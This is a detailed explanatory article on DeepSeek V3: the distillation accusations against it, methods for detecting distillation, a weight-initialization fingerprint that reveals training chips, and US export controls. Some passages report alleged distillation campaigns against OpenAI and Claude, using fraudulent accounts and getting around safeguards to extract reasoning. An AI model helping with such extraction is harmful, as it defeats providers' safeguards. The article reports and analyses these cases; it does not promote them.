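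The price for competitors also fell as soon as DeepSeek published its methods in the V3 report. They no longer had to discover for themselves that 8-bit training works at this scale, or how to keep traffic between experts from slowing it down. Lambert expected that training a model as good as V3 would really cost about $5.5 million within a few years, once others had learned the methods and built open tools around them.

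## Did DeepSeek train on the outputs of American models?

DeepSeek trained its models on at least some text written by American models, since the company has acknowledged finding such text in its web data. DeepSeek staff probably also collected it deliberately at some point. But nobody has published evidence that would let an outsider confirm deliberate collection for the original V3 or R1, and the most detailed accusations mostly concern later models.

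If other companies paid for part of the computing behind V3, a developer who wanted to match it without their help might have to spend more than DeepSeek did.

### Three practices with one name

In the clearest case of distillation, a developer sends questions to another company's model and trains on the answers or reasoning it gets back. A developer can also train on a dataset someone else made this way, such as UltraChat, a public collection of conversations generated with ChatGPT. Some people also use the word when a developer accidentally trains on ChatGPT's answers because they appear in web pages it collected.

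OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, so a customer who collects outputs for that purpose breaks a contract. Someone who gets those outputs from a public dataset or web pages may never have agreed to the terms.

OpenAI and Anthropic also accuse DeepSeek of using their models as graders. In reinforcement learning, a strong model can score answers to open-ended questions that no program can check. These scores can improve the model being trained even if it never trains on text written by the stronger model.

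### What the borrowed computing is worth

The teacher's answers would have cost little at retail prices. A blogger, zeetwii, in *So you want to steal a model?*, priced the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies in February 2026. The calculation assumes 8,000 tokens per exchange and $25 per million tokens, the price of Anthropic's most expensive model in the comparison:

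16 million × 8,000 × $25 per million ≈ $3.2 million

We can use the same assumptions to estimate the price of DeepSeek's share of those exchanges. We can also estimate the price of all the examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune V3 and R1, under the extreme assumption that an American model wrote every one.

| Text from the teacher | Tokens | Price | Compared with V3's $5.576 million |
|---|---|---|---|
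| 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek | 1.2 billion | $30,000 | 0.5% |
| R1's roughly 800,000 fine-tuning examples | 6.4 billion | $160,000 | 3% |
| V3's 1.5 million fine-tuning examples | 12 billion | $300,000 | 5% |
| 16 million exchanges, all three companies | 128 billion | $3.2 million | 57% |

The retail price of an answer covers the cost of generating it, but only a small part of what the provider spent developing the model. It isn't obvious how much of that development cost to add to DeepSeek's total, because OpenAI would have spent the same amount if DeepSeek had never sent it a question.

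Any saving from using American models' outputs is better measured by what DeepSeek would have had to pay for equally good data from another source. If people had written V3's 1.5 million examples at $10 each, the examples would have cost $15 million, almost three times as much as the final run. The saving on reasoning data could be much smaller, because DeepSeek declared a cost of only $202,000 for R1-Zero, which it says learned to reason without any examples.

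DeepSeek could have collected more text from American models by accident than on purpose. If 1 percent of V3's 14.8 trillion pre-training tokens came from those models, that would be 148 billion tokens, more than in all 16 million exchanges. Most of that text would be much less useful for training, per token, than answers to carefully chosen questions, and every other developer who collected the same pages also got it for free.

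The amount of text is also a poor guide to how much it helped. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by a Google model. It beat o1-preview, the first public version of OpenAI's reasoning model, by up to 27 percent on competition mathematics. So even the smallest amount of text in the table could substantially affect a model's abilities.

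### The accusations of 2025

The first accusations came within days of Nvidia's record loss. Fortune (2025) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs to help train R1. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was evidence of distillation but, as Fortune noted, gave no details. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, Microsoft's researchers had seen large flows of data in 2024 through OpenAI's API, the interface that other companies' programs use to send questions to a model. The timing fits the training of V3 and R1, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft published the number of accounts, the amount of data or any of the questions.

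In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on China repeated the accusation. Its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), stated as fact that DeepSeek had trained on material unlawfully obtained from American models. In the report itself, the committee said only that this was "highly likely".

The committee wrote that DeepSeek staff had bought dozens of accounts under aliases and hidden their payments behind a network of international banking channels. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around safeguards to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models, and had used the models to grade answers and filter training data. OpenAI also said that R1's reasoning structures and phrases resembled those of its own models. Anyone can run R1, so outsiders could have tested this last claim if OpenAI had given examples of the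 phrases.

These statements are more specific than those of January, and they do concern R1, but the only evidence for them is OpenAI's description of records that nobody else has seen. Some later writers left out the committee's qualifier "highly likely". Mahmood, for example, told the same committee in written testimony that DeepSeek had carried out the first highly publicized distillation attack to create R1.

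The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* judged distillation likely because DeepSeek had good reasons to do it and the methods were widely available. That is a sensible starting assumption, but the same reasoning applies to almost every company that was trying to catch up with OpenAI at the time.

### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI wrote to the committee again on 12 February 2026, in a memo mainly about later models. According to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using American models' outputs to train the next generation of R1, and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defenses. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief on the memo by the think tank FDD, also mentions claims that the updated R1 of 2025 had drawn on Google's Gemini.

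Eleven days later, Anthropic published the first substantial numbers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, rewording politically sensitive answers |
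| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, tool use |

DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the total. Anthropic attributed the traffic to it with "high confidence" based on network addresses, shared payment methods, synchronized timing and request metadata that it traced to specific researchers. Some of the prompts were also suspicious. They gave Claude a finished answer and asked for the step-by-step reasoning that might have led to it, which would be useful data for training a reasoning model.

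Anthropic's statement is fairly strong evidence that DeepSeek distilled Claude at some point, but weak evidence that it did so to train V3 or R1, because Anthropic did not date the DeepSeek campaign or name any DeepSeek model that had benefited from it.

The American government then took up the accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported an April memo in which the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused actors based mostly in China, in general terms. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory that named six companies. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as writing that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

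According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies also called the $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the true cost of data from "extensive malicious distillation". They described a campaign that had run since late 2024 and supplied training data for R1 and V3.

Most of the models on the agencies' list of teachers came out too late for DeepSeek to have trained the original V3 or R1 on their outputs. The list includes Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1, previews of Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Anthropic released Claude 3.7, the oldest of these, in February 2025, when V3 and R1 were already public. Only the GPT-4 variants on the list are old enough to have been used for the V3 of December 2024, the model the $5.6 million refers to. DeepSeek released several updates under the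 names V3 and R1 during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those. If so, they used evidence about the updates to criticize the reported cost of the original.

The advisory also adds less independent evidence than readers might expect from three agencies. It repeats details that Anthropic had published in February, such as MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours. The agencies may well have seen private records too, but they did not release any.

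Later accusations have had less to do with V3. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges in five newer campaigns to distill Claude and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that such figures don't measure how much China's AI companies depend on distillation.

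### DeepSeek's answer

DeepSeek gave its fullest reply in documents that accompanied the *Nature* paper in September 2025, and the passage appears in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that they had trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without synthetic data. They had noticed that some pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the model might have learned indirectly. They denied intentionally adding OpenAI's outputs during the "cooldown", the last part of pre-training, when developers often switch to their best data.

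DeepSeek's admission of accidental intake is credible because it was against the company's interest. Its denial covers only pre-training, but a developer who had collected answers from GPT-4o would most likely use them in post-training. DeepSeek's V3 report names the company's own models as the source of its post-training data. An early R1-type model supplied the reasoning examples, and the older DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote answers for tasks such as creative writing, and people checked those answers. According to the Scientific American article, DeepSeek also told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has not released the examples it used, so outsiders cannot look for signs that another company's model wrote them.

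Chinese officials responded to the 2026 advisory mostly by defending distillation in principle. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral method that American companies also use, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run Global Times. Neither DeepSeek nor the other five companies replied to reporters' requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

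### What could R1 have copied from o1?

People who doubted the accusation pointed out that OpenAI had hidden the reasoning R1 was supposed to have copied. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and showed users only a summary of its reasoning. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November, just over two months later. R1 writes out its reasoning in full, and it could not have learned to do so from text that OpenAI never displayed.

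This is a good argument against the simplest version of the charge, that DeepSeek downloaded o1's reasoning and trained on it. But DeepSeek could have learned from OpenAI's models in other ways. o1's final answers were visible, and a developer could have used them to check the answers of a model in training. GPT-4o would write out its steps when asked. A user could also have given o1's answers to another model and asked it to reconstruct the reasoning, much as Anthropic later described. And if OpenAI's account to the House committee is right, DeepSeek's employees did get some reasoning out of OpenAI's models by circumventing the safeguards.

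DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero is a better defense than the timing. The company says it trained the model with reinforcement learning alone, which left no stage at which developers could have fed it someone else's reasoning. Text from OpenAI's models could still have reached R1-Zero through the web pages used to train V3, the model it was built on. To address this, Guo and colleagues noted in the *Nature* paper's supplement that V3's pre-training data ended in July 2024, before any developer had released an advanced reasoning model. They also applied the method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model from before o1's release, and found that the resulting model did much better on competition mathematics than Alibaba's own instruction-trained version.

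So outsiders can be fairly confident that the central method works without o1's reasoning. Lewis Tunstall, the reviewer from Hugging Face, said in *Nature*'s news article that he couldn't rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's examples, but he thought the recipe was probably good enough not to need them. Copying is harder to rule out for the released R1 than for R1-Zero, because DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 800,000 examples, and a few thousand taken from another company's model would be very hard to find among them.

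### What the models' answers can reveal

The day after V3's release, TechCrunch reported that the model often claimed to be ChatGPT, including in five of eight attempts in one test. This shows only that V3's training data contained text in which an assistant introduced itself as ChatGPT, which is common on the web, though many people took it as a confession. TechCrunch also noted that Google's Gemini, when asked in Chinese, had claimed to be a Baidu chatbot, and few people would conclude from this that Google had distilled Baidu's model. A careful distiller would delete such sentences, so the test is likely to miss deliberate copying while flagging models whose developers collected web text carelessly.

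Researchers have also looked for similarities in style. The most widely quoted result comes from *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), by Bitton, Bitton and Nisan of the detection company Copyleaks. They trained three classifiers to assign a text to one of four model families (Claude, Gemini, Llama or OpenAI's) and accepted an answer only if all three agreed. On texts from those families, this method had a precision of 99.88 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.04 percent. They then tested the method on models from other families, and it assigned 74.2 percent of R1's texts to OpenAI.

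The low error rate does not carry over to R1, because Bitton and colleagues measured it on texts written by one of the four candidate models, and R1 was not among them. For comparison, they also tested Microsoft's Phi-4. The classifiers failed to agree on 99.3 percent of its texts, which the researchers took as a sign that Phi-4 had its own style. But Microsoft had trained Phi-4 on large amounts of synthetic data and named GPT-4 as its teacher. Since the test missed that known link to an OpenAI model, its result for R1 is weak evidence either way.

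Sun, Yin and colleagues trained another classifier for *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) to tell apart texts by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and it was right 97.1 percent of the time. DeepSeek's texts are evidently easy to distinguish from ChatGPT's when DeepSeek is one of the options. This is compatible with the earlier result, since a text can be closer to OpenAI's style than to three others and still have recognizable features of its own.

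*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), by Lee, Zhou and colleagues, measures similarity directly. They gave many models the same prompts and had a language model rate how closely each answer resembled GPT-4o's, on a scale of 1 to 5. V3 scored 4.10, compared with 3.63 for Llama 3.1 70B and 4.24 for an earlier version of GPT-4o. They interpreted a high score as a high degree of distillation, but couldn't check this on models already known to have been trained on another model's outputs, so the measure's error rate is unknown. Two developers could also arrive at similar models independently if both wanted clear, polite, well-organized answers.

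The only way to find out how often such methods fail is to test them on models whose teachers are known. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) trained small student models on the outputs of several larger ones, then tried to identify each student's teacher from its writing. Shared words and phrases were unreliable clues. Patterns in the order of parts of speech, such as frequent use of an adjective followed by two nouns, worked better. But the method picks the most likely teacher from a fixed list, and each student had learned one task from one teacher. V3 may have had no deliberate teacher, or several, and it also trained on trillions of tokens from the web.

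None of these tests could distinguish deliberate distillation from training on web text that happened to contain ChatGPT's output. ChatGPT's sentences have the same style whether DeepSeek paid for them or found them on a forum. A strong enough resemblance to ChatGPT might suggest intent, but nobody knows how much resemblance the web alone would produce in a model like V3. To find out, a researcher would have to train the same model twice, once on pages from before ChatGPT's release and once on newer ones.

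### What the weights add

V3's published weights are of limited help in answering this question. Researchers can often tell when one model was fine-tuned from another, because fine-tuning changes the original weights only slightly. But a model trained on another model's text starts with its own weights and doesn't copy any of the other's. OpenAI also keeps the weights of GPT-4o and o1 private, so outsiders can't compare them with V3's.

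Open weights let anyone calculate the probability a model assigns to a given passage. If V3 assigned a particular GPT-4o answer a much higher probability than similar answers that could not have been in its training data, DeepSeek might have trained on that answer. This method works badly for large models trained on most of their text only once or a few times. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) tested several such methods on models with public training data and found that most did barely better than guessing. Fine-tuning examples may be easier to detect, since developers often train on them repeatedly.

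A watermark would make a much better test. The provider uses a secret key to bias its model's word choices slightly, leaving a pattern that readers don't notice but a statistical test can detect. Sander and colleagues found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a model trained on watermarked text picks up traces of this pattern. With access to that model's weights, they could detect the traces with a chance of error below 1 in 100,000, even when only 5 percent of the training text carried the watermark. If OpenAI had used a separate key for suspicious accounts, the same test could have distinguished the answers sent to those accounts from text on the open web. OpenAI has never said that it watermarked the answers it sold in 2024, and nobody can add a watermark to them afterwards.

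### What the providers' logs add

The providers' access logs are much better evidence of deliberate collection than V3's outputs. The logs record which accounts sent which prompts, when, and how often, whereas picking up model outputs by accident leaves no such record. Tens of thousands of near-identical prompts from coordinated accounts are hard to explain as ordinary use.

However, Anthropic could trace accounts to DeepSeek's researchers, but its logs could not show what they did with the answers. A company can collect answers to compare its own model with a competitor's, or collect them as training data and then decide not to use them. Attribution can also be wrong, because many users in China reach American models through resellers. Anthropic described one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

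OpenAI and Anthropic hold the logs, but they also compete with DeepSeek, and a rival that built its models cheaply looks less impressive if it copied theirs. Anthropic argued in the same statement that distillation strengthened the case for export controls, which it already supported. Having a stake in the conclusion doesn't mean that either company invented its findings, and Anthropic would have taken a considerable risk by publishing false counts about named competitors. But outsiders can't check whether Anthropic's 150,000 exchanges include false matches, or how many questions OpenAI's records from 2024 contain.

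OpenAI could settle much of this without publishing its logs. It still knows which answers it sent to the suspected accounts, and anyone can download V3 and R1. An independent laboratory could compare the probabilities the two models assign to those answers with the probabilities they assign to similar answers OpenAI never sent. A clear difference would link the accounts to a particular model, which neither the logs nor the weights can do alone. A null result would prove little, because such tests often fail.

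## Do the weights show which chips were used?

The weights only partly show which chips were used. V3's weights carry a trace of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which fits the H800s that DeepSeek declared. But the banned H100s would have left the same trace, so the trace can't settle the accusation that DeepSeek secretly trained V3 on them. For DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, the same method points to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after Hopper.

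Will DePue published the method on 12 November 2026 through Unemployment Labs, the research group he leads. It relies on an initialization fingerprint, the traces that a model's random starting numbers leave in its trained weights. The arrangement of those numbers depends on the chip that generated them.

Until then, outsiders mostly had to rely on developers to say which hardware they used, and many developers don't say. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* searched the documentation of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of May 2026 for signs of the hardware used in training. It noted, for example, that DeepSeek had been widely reported to train on Huawei's Ascend chips but had not disclosed this in its model cards or technical reports.

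### How a chip leaves a trace

Every parameter needs a value before training starts. Developers take these values from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns one number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed and settings always give the same sequence, so engineers can repeat an experiment exactly. PyTorch, the software framework behind most large AI models, uses a generator called Philox on graphics processors.

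A graphics processor splits the job among many parallel workers, called threads. The seed determines a fixed list of numbers for each thread. The first thread fills the first position, the second fills the second, and so on until every thread has placed one number. The first thread then fills the next position, and the cycle repeats. The number of threads therefore determines where each number goes.

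Suppose one chip has three threads, A to C, and another has four, A to D. Both start from the same seed and fill twelve positions. A2 is the second number on thread A's list.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | A4 | B4 | C4 |
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | D3 |

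The two chips' rows match in the first three positions and nowhere after that, though many of the same numbers appear in both. Someone who knew the seed could use the order of the numbers alone to work out how many threads the chip had.

On a real chip, the hardware determines the number of threads. Owen (2026) explains in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that PyTorch runs 2,048 threads on each of the chip's processing units whenever the set of weights is large enough.

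| Chips | Generation | Processing units | Threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM version), H800, H200 | Hopper | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | Blackwell | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | Blackwell | 152 | 311,296 |

A matrix the size of one of V3's experts, 2,048 by 7,168, has about 14.7 million parameters. A Hopper chip would need about 54 rounds to fill it with random values in a single operation. Only the first round's values would land in the same places as on a Blackwell chip, so a researcher who guessed the right seed but the wrong chip would find that fewer than 2 percent of the values matched.

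### What survives training

Training adjusts most parameters many thousands of times, but it leaves a few almost untouched. A language model has a row of parameters for each token in its vocabulary, including some tokens that developers reserve for later use. If a token never occurs in the training text, its row can keep its starting values.

According to Antipov, DePue selected 469 such rows in V4-Flash, one of the two V4 models, and ran standard PyTorch on a physical B300. This reproduced 461 rows with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of those matched to the last bit. He could not reproduce the values on an H100. In Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, only 13 rows had survived, and DePue reproduced all of them on a GB200.

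The other parameters change a great deal but keep some connection to their starting values. Earlier research had found this without trying to identify hardware. *SeedPrints* (2025) showed that random starting weights make a model favor certain tokens before it has learned anything, and that these preferences remain measurable throughout training. The researchers could use them to tell which seed a model came from. *Sign Lock-In* (2026) found that most weights never cross zero, so they keep the sign, plus or minus, that they started with.

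DePue did not know the seeds, so he had to search for them. For each candidate pair of seed and thread layout, he could generate the starting values that the pair would have produced and compare them with the published weights. He then tested the best pair, without further adjustment, on weights he had kept out of the search. This test matters because a large search always finds a pair that fits the searched weights by chance, but such a pair would not be expected to fit other weights.

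A simple calculation shows how a faint trace can become unmistakable. Suppose a researcher uses a candidate pair to predict the signs of *n* weights. A wrong pair will be right about half the time. The distance from that result, in standard deviations or "sigma", is:

sigma = (correct predictions − *n*/2) / (√*n*/2)

If the pair predicts 51 percent of a million signs correctly, the result is (510,000 − 500,000) / 500 = 20 standard deviations above chance. That leaves no real doubt, even though the researcher could learn almost nothing from any single weight. V3 has 671 billion parameters, so even a much weaker trace could be detectable. The same reasoning applies when researchers compare the values themselves instead of their signs.

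### Could the matches be luck?

DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout, so some wrong combinations would score highly by chance. A wrong combination has about one chance in 3.5 million of reaching 5 sigma, the level at which physicists usually announce a discovery, so about 1.7 million out of 6 trillion wrong combinations would reach it.

A match therefore has to be far better than 5 sigma to count as evidence. Unemployment Labs expected the best chance match in the whole search to reach about 8 sigma. Perfectly random noise would give a little over 7, so its threshold is slightly cautious. The strongest evidence for each of the six Chinese models that DePue linked to Blackwell ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test he reported reached 20, so luck can't plausibly explain any of these results.

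The highest scores probably come from rows that training barely changed. When every prediction is right, the formula above reduces to √*n*, so a score of 1,385 sigma requires about 1.9 million nearly unchanged values. V4-Flash's 469 rows would contain 1.92 million values if each row has 4,096, a common length.

The range from 49 to 1,385 applies only to the six Blackwell models. DePue matched V3 to Hopper, so the range does not show how strong the V3 result is.

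High scores also can't rule out a mistake in the reasoning. If another chip arranged its numbers the same way as a Blackwell chip, the match would be just as strong, but the conclusion would be wrong. To find such mistakes, DePue needed models whose hardware was already known, and had to look for other chips that could produce the same pattern.

### Testing the method on known hardware

DePue's results matched the disclosures for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. That is a good record, but the sample is not large. A method that was wrong 12 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting all 24 right.

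A test made up mostly of Hopper models would prove little, because a method that always answered "Hopper" would get all of them right. At least one of the models, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, used the GB200 for one phase of training, according to its technical report, and it matched the 152-unit layout as expected. The experiments on physical chips are even better evidence, because the B300 reproduced V4-Flash's rows and the H100 did not.

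The order of the results also supports the method. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group each had earlier models that matched Hopper and later ones that matched Blackwell, and none of the main models went back to matching Hopper. If the method were detecting some accident of model design, its results would be unlikely to follow the order in which Nvidia released its chips.

DePue found one alternative explanation for the Blackwell matches. Engineers can configure the MI300X, a chip made by Nvidia's main competitor, AMD, to use only 148 or 152 of its processing units. According to Owen, the researchers confirmed that an MI300X configured this way reproduces the Blackwell layouts. The United States also restricts exports of the MI300X to China, so it would have been no easier to buy there.

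To tell Nvidia chips from AMD chips, the researchers used a calculation that gives very slightly different results on each. In V4-Flash, they found 377 values where the results differed. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The other 14 matched neither, perhaps because training had changed them slightly.

The same test was inconclusive for the other five models, probably because it depends on tiny differences that remain only in weights that training barely changed. Unemployment Labs considers AMD chips very unlikely for those models because a company would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way. That is a sensible judgment about how engineers behave, but it is weaker evidence than the numerical test on V4-Flash.

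### What the result means for V3

V3's match with Hopper means DeepSeek generated the model's starting weights on chips with 132 processing units. This agrees with DeepSeek's technical report and with Zhao and colleagues' later statement that the cluster used the SXM version of the H800.

It does exclude some chips, though hardly anyone had accused DeepSeek of starting V3 on them. An A100 has 108 processing units by Nvidia's specifications, so DeepSeek did not start V3 on the 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer had bought years earlier. The plug-in PCIe version of the H100 has 114, which rules it out too. DeepSeek did not start V3 on Blackwell chips either.

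The fingerprint can't help settle the January 2025 accusation about H100s. An H800 fills a matrix with random numbers in the same way as an SXM H100, because its slower links to other chips play no part in that step. The H200, which has more memory, also leaves the same pattern. Unemployment Labs states this limit clearly, and its table marks the H800 as DeepSeek's disclosure rather than the lab's own finding.

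The result would have been the same whether or not DeepSeek had trained V3 on H100s, so someone who thought there was a 20 percent chance that it had should still think so. DeepSeek passed a test that it could have failed, but its critics wanted a test that would show which chips it used.

DeepSeek had named its chips, so V3 may also have been one of the 24 models that DePue used to check the method. Even so, the result would not be circular, because the other 23 models would still support the method. V3's match would be modest evidence that DeepSeek was truthful about the chip generation.

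DePue matched V4-Flash to the B200 or B300 and the larger V4-Pro to the GB200 or GB300. All of these chips need an American license for export to China, and Unemployment Labs knew of no such license. Officials in Washington had already alleged that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips, but had published no technical evidence.

However, V4 came out sixteen months after V3, and the chips used for it have no bearing on what V3 cost. At most, the V4 result might make a reader trust DeepSeek less in general, but it is weak grounds even for that, because DeepSeek could have legally rented Blackwell chips outside China.

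### From the starting weights to the whole run

The fingerprint is evidence about the chips that generated V3's starting weights, a step that would have taken the cluster seconds. Pre-training took almost two months, by DeepSeek's figures. The fingerprint is evidence about the chips used for pre-training only to the extent that developers usually generate starting weights on the chips they train on.

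Ordinarily, the same program creates the starting weights and then begins training, so both happen on the same chips. But developers regularly save a model during training so that they can resume after a failure, and they could resume on different hardware. Unemployment Labs therefore wrote that the fingerprint "supports, without proving" the inference that the model was trained on the same type of chip that created its starting weights.

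A developer can change chips while building a model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7-Code, released six weeks before Kimi K3, is built on weights that match Hopper, but a small part of it matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot AI probably added that part later, when it had access to newer chips. A researcher who examined only the older weights would have concluded that the company had used Hopper alone.

For the same reason, the fingerprint can't show which chips DeepSeek used for R1's reinforcement learning. R1 began with V3's trained base model instead of fresh random numbers, so any trace in its weights comes from V3. If DeepSeek had trained R1 on Blackwell or Huawei chips instead of the H800s it declared, R1 would still carry V3's Hopper pattern.

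Chinese-made chips pose a similar problem. DePue matched the newest models he could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun to Nvidia's Hopper chips. Yet Hugging Face found Huawei's Ascend chips in the training documentation of a Zhipu model, though not in that of any other notable laboratory's models. The two findings may concern different models. But Zhipu could also have started a model on Nvidia chips and then trained it on Huawei's, which would leave the same fingerprint as using Nvidia chips throughout.

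The absence of an Nvidia pattern is even harder to interpret. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialized AI chips, and DePue found no Nvidia pattern in the weights. This fits Meituan's account, but a developer could also set a model's starting weights in a way that leaves no pattern and then train it on Nvidia chips.

DePue's method gives no information about most of what people disputed in V3's cost table. The thread count is a property of a single chip, so it is the same whether a developer owns eight chips or 50,000. DePue therefore had to estimate V3's cluster size separately. The starting values were set before training began, so they can't show how many hours of training followed.

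The trace should fade as training goes on, so less of the starting pattern might remain if DeepSeek had trained V3 on, for example, twice the declared number of tokens. The speed of fading also depends on how strongly each training step changes the weights, among other settings. As with V3's benchmark scores, researchers could estimate the token count from the strength of the trace only with comparison runs on DeepSeek's own recipe and data.

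The weights also don't show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law. A chip DeepSeek rented in Malaysia would leave the same pattern as one smuggled into Hangzhou.

### How strong a claim did DePue make?

DePue's public statements were stronger than his report. PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026) reproduces his announcement on X, in which he wrote of "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four companies had built their newest models on Blackwell chips. The Polish magazine called the evidence circumstantial. The report's own wording also varies. Its main table lists the chip each model was "started on", while the findings below it describe the models as appearing "Blackwell-trained".

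Many news accounts left out this distinction. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* called the findings strong evidence that the companies had used Blackwell chips for training. Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints* described the patterns as "consistent only with" Blackwell, although it mentions the AMD alternative further down. Сизов (2026), in *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї*, was more careful, noting that the results don't mean the companies trained these models entirely on Nvidia chips, or that anyone necessarily violated export controls.

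DePue published his code and samples of the weights so that others could repeat some of the experiments. Four days after the report came out, Antipov wrote that nobody had yet independently confirmed all of its conclusions. Repeating the central test on V4-Flash should require only one B300, the recovered seed and standard PyTorch. A second team could confirm the most important measurement, without help from DeepSeek, by getting the same 445 exact rows.

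### Could DeepSeek have hidden the trace?

Shortly before DeepSeek was expected to release its next model in 2026, a senior American official said the company had trained it on Blackwell chips and would probably remove technical indicators of this, according to Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. If DeepSeek did remove anything from V4, it left the starting values in V4-Flash's unused rows.

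Now that the method is public, developers can easily evade it. They could generate the starting weights on an ordinary computer processor, which doesn't divide the work in this way. Overwriting the unused rows would remove the clearest traces, though not the faint ones in the trained weights. Developers could also choose a less predictable seed. PyTorch accepts about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ seeds, roughly three million times the number of combinations DePue tried. His search presumably succeeded because engineers tend to pick small, memorable numbers.

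A company could even create a false trace by generating a model's starting weights on a few H800s and then training it on other chips. A matching fingerprint will therefore be weaker evidence for future models than it is for V3. DeepSeek released V3 almost two years before DePue described the method, so it had little reason to disguise how it generated the starting weights, and it can't alter the copies people have already downloaded.

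## Which chips did DeepSeek hold, and what did that say about export controls?

DeepSeek has acknowledged owning A100s and H800s. The United States no longer lets Nvidia sell either chip to China, but DeepSeek could have bought both lawfully before the bans. American officials allege that it also had H100s, which it could not have bought lawfully, but they have published no evidence. The evidence that DeepSeek used banned chips is much stronger for V4, in 2026, than for V3 or R1.

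People on every side of the export-control debate cited V3's reported $5.6 million training cost to support their position. When DeepSeek bought its chips matters more to that debate than the training cost, because a ban on sales doesn't take away chips a company already owns.

### Which chips were lawful, and when

The first controls, in October 2022, covered only chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia complied by slowing the H100's links but not its arithmetic, and sold the result as the H800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the limit on links, so arithmetic speed alone could bring a chip under the ban. Nvidia then designed the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic than the H100 but has more memory. SemiAnalysis noted that the extra memory helped DeepSeek serve its models to customers efficiently. From April 2025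 Nvidia needed a license to sell the H20 to China too. Shipments had not resumed by that December, according to Caixin Global (2025).

| Chip | Lawful to sell to China | DeepSeek's disclosures | Analysts' estimates | US officials' allegations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until October 2022 | Owns some | 10,000 | |
| H100 | Not since October 2022 | | 10,000 | "Large volumes" |
| H800 | Until October 2023 | 2,048 for V3, 512 for R1 | 10,000 | |
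| H20 | Until April 2025 | | 30,000, including orders | |
| H200 | From 2026, with conditions | | | |
| Blackwell | Never | | Created V4's starting weights | Trained V4 |

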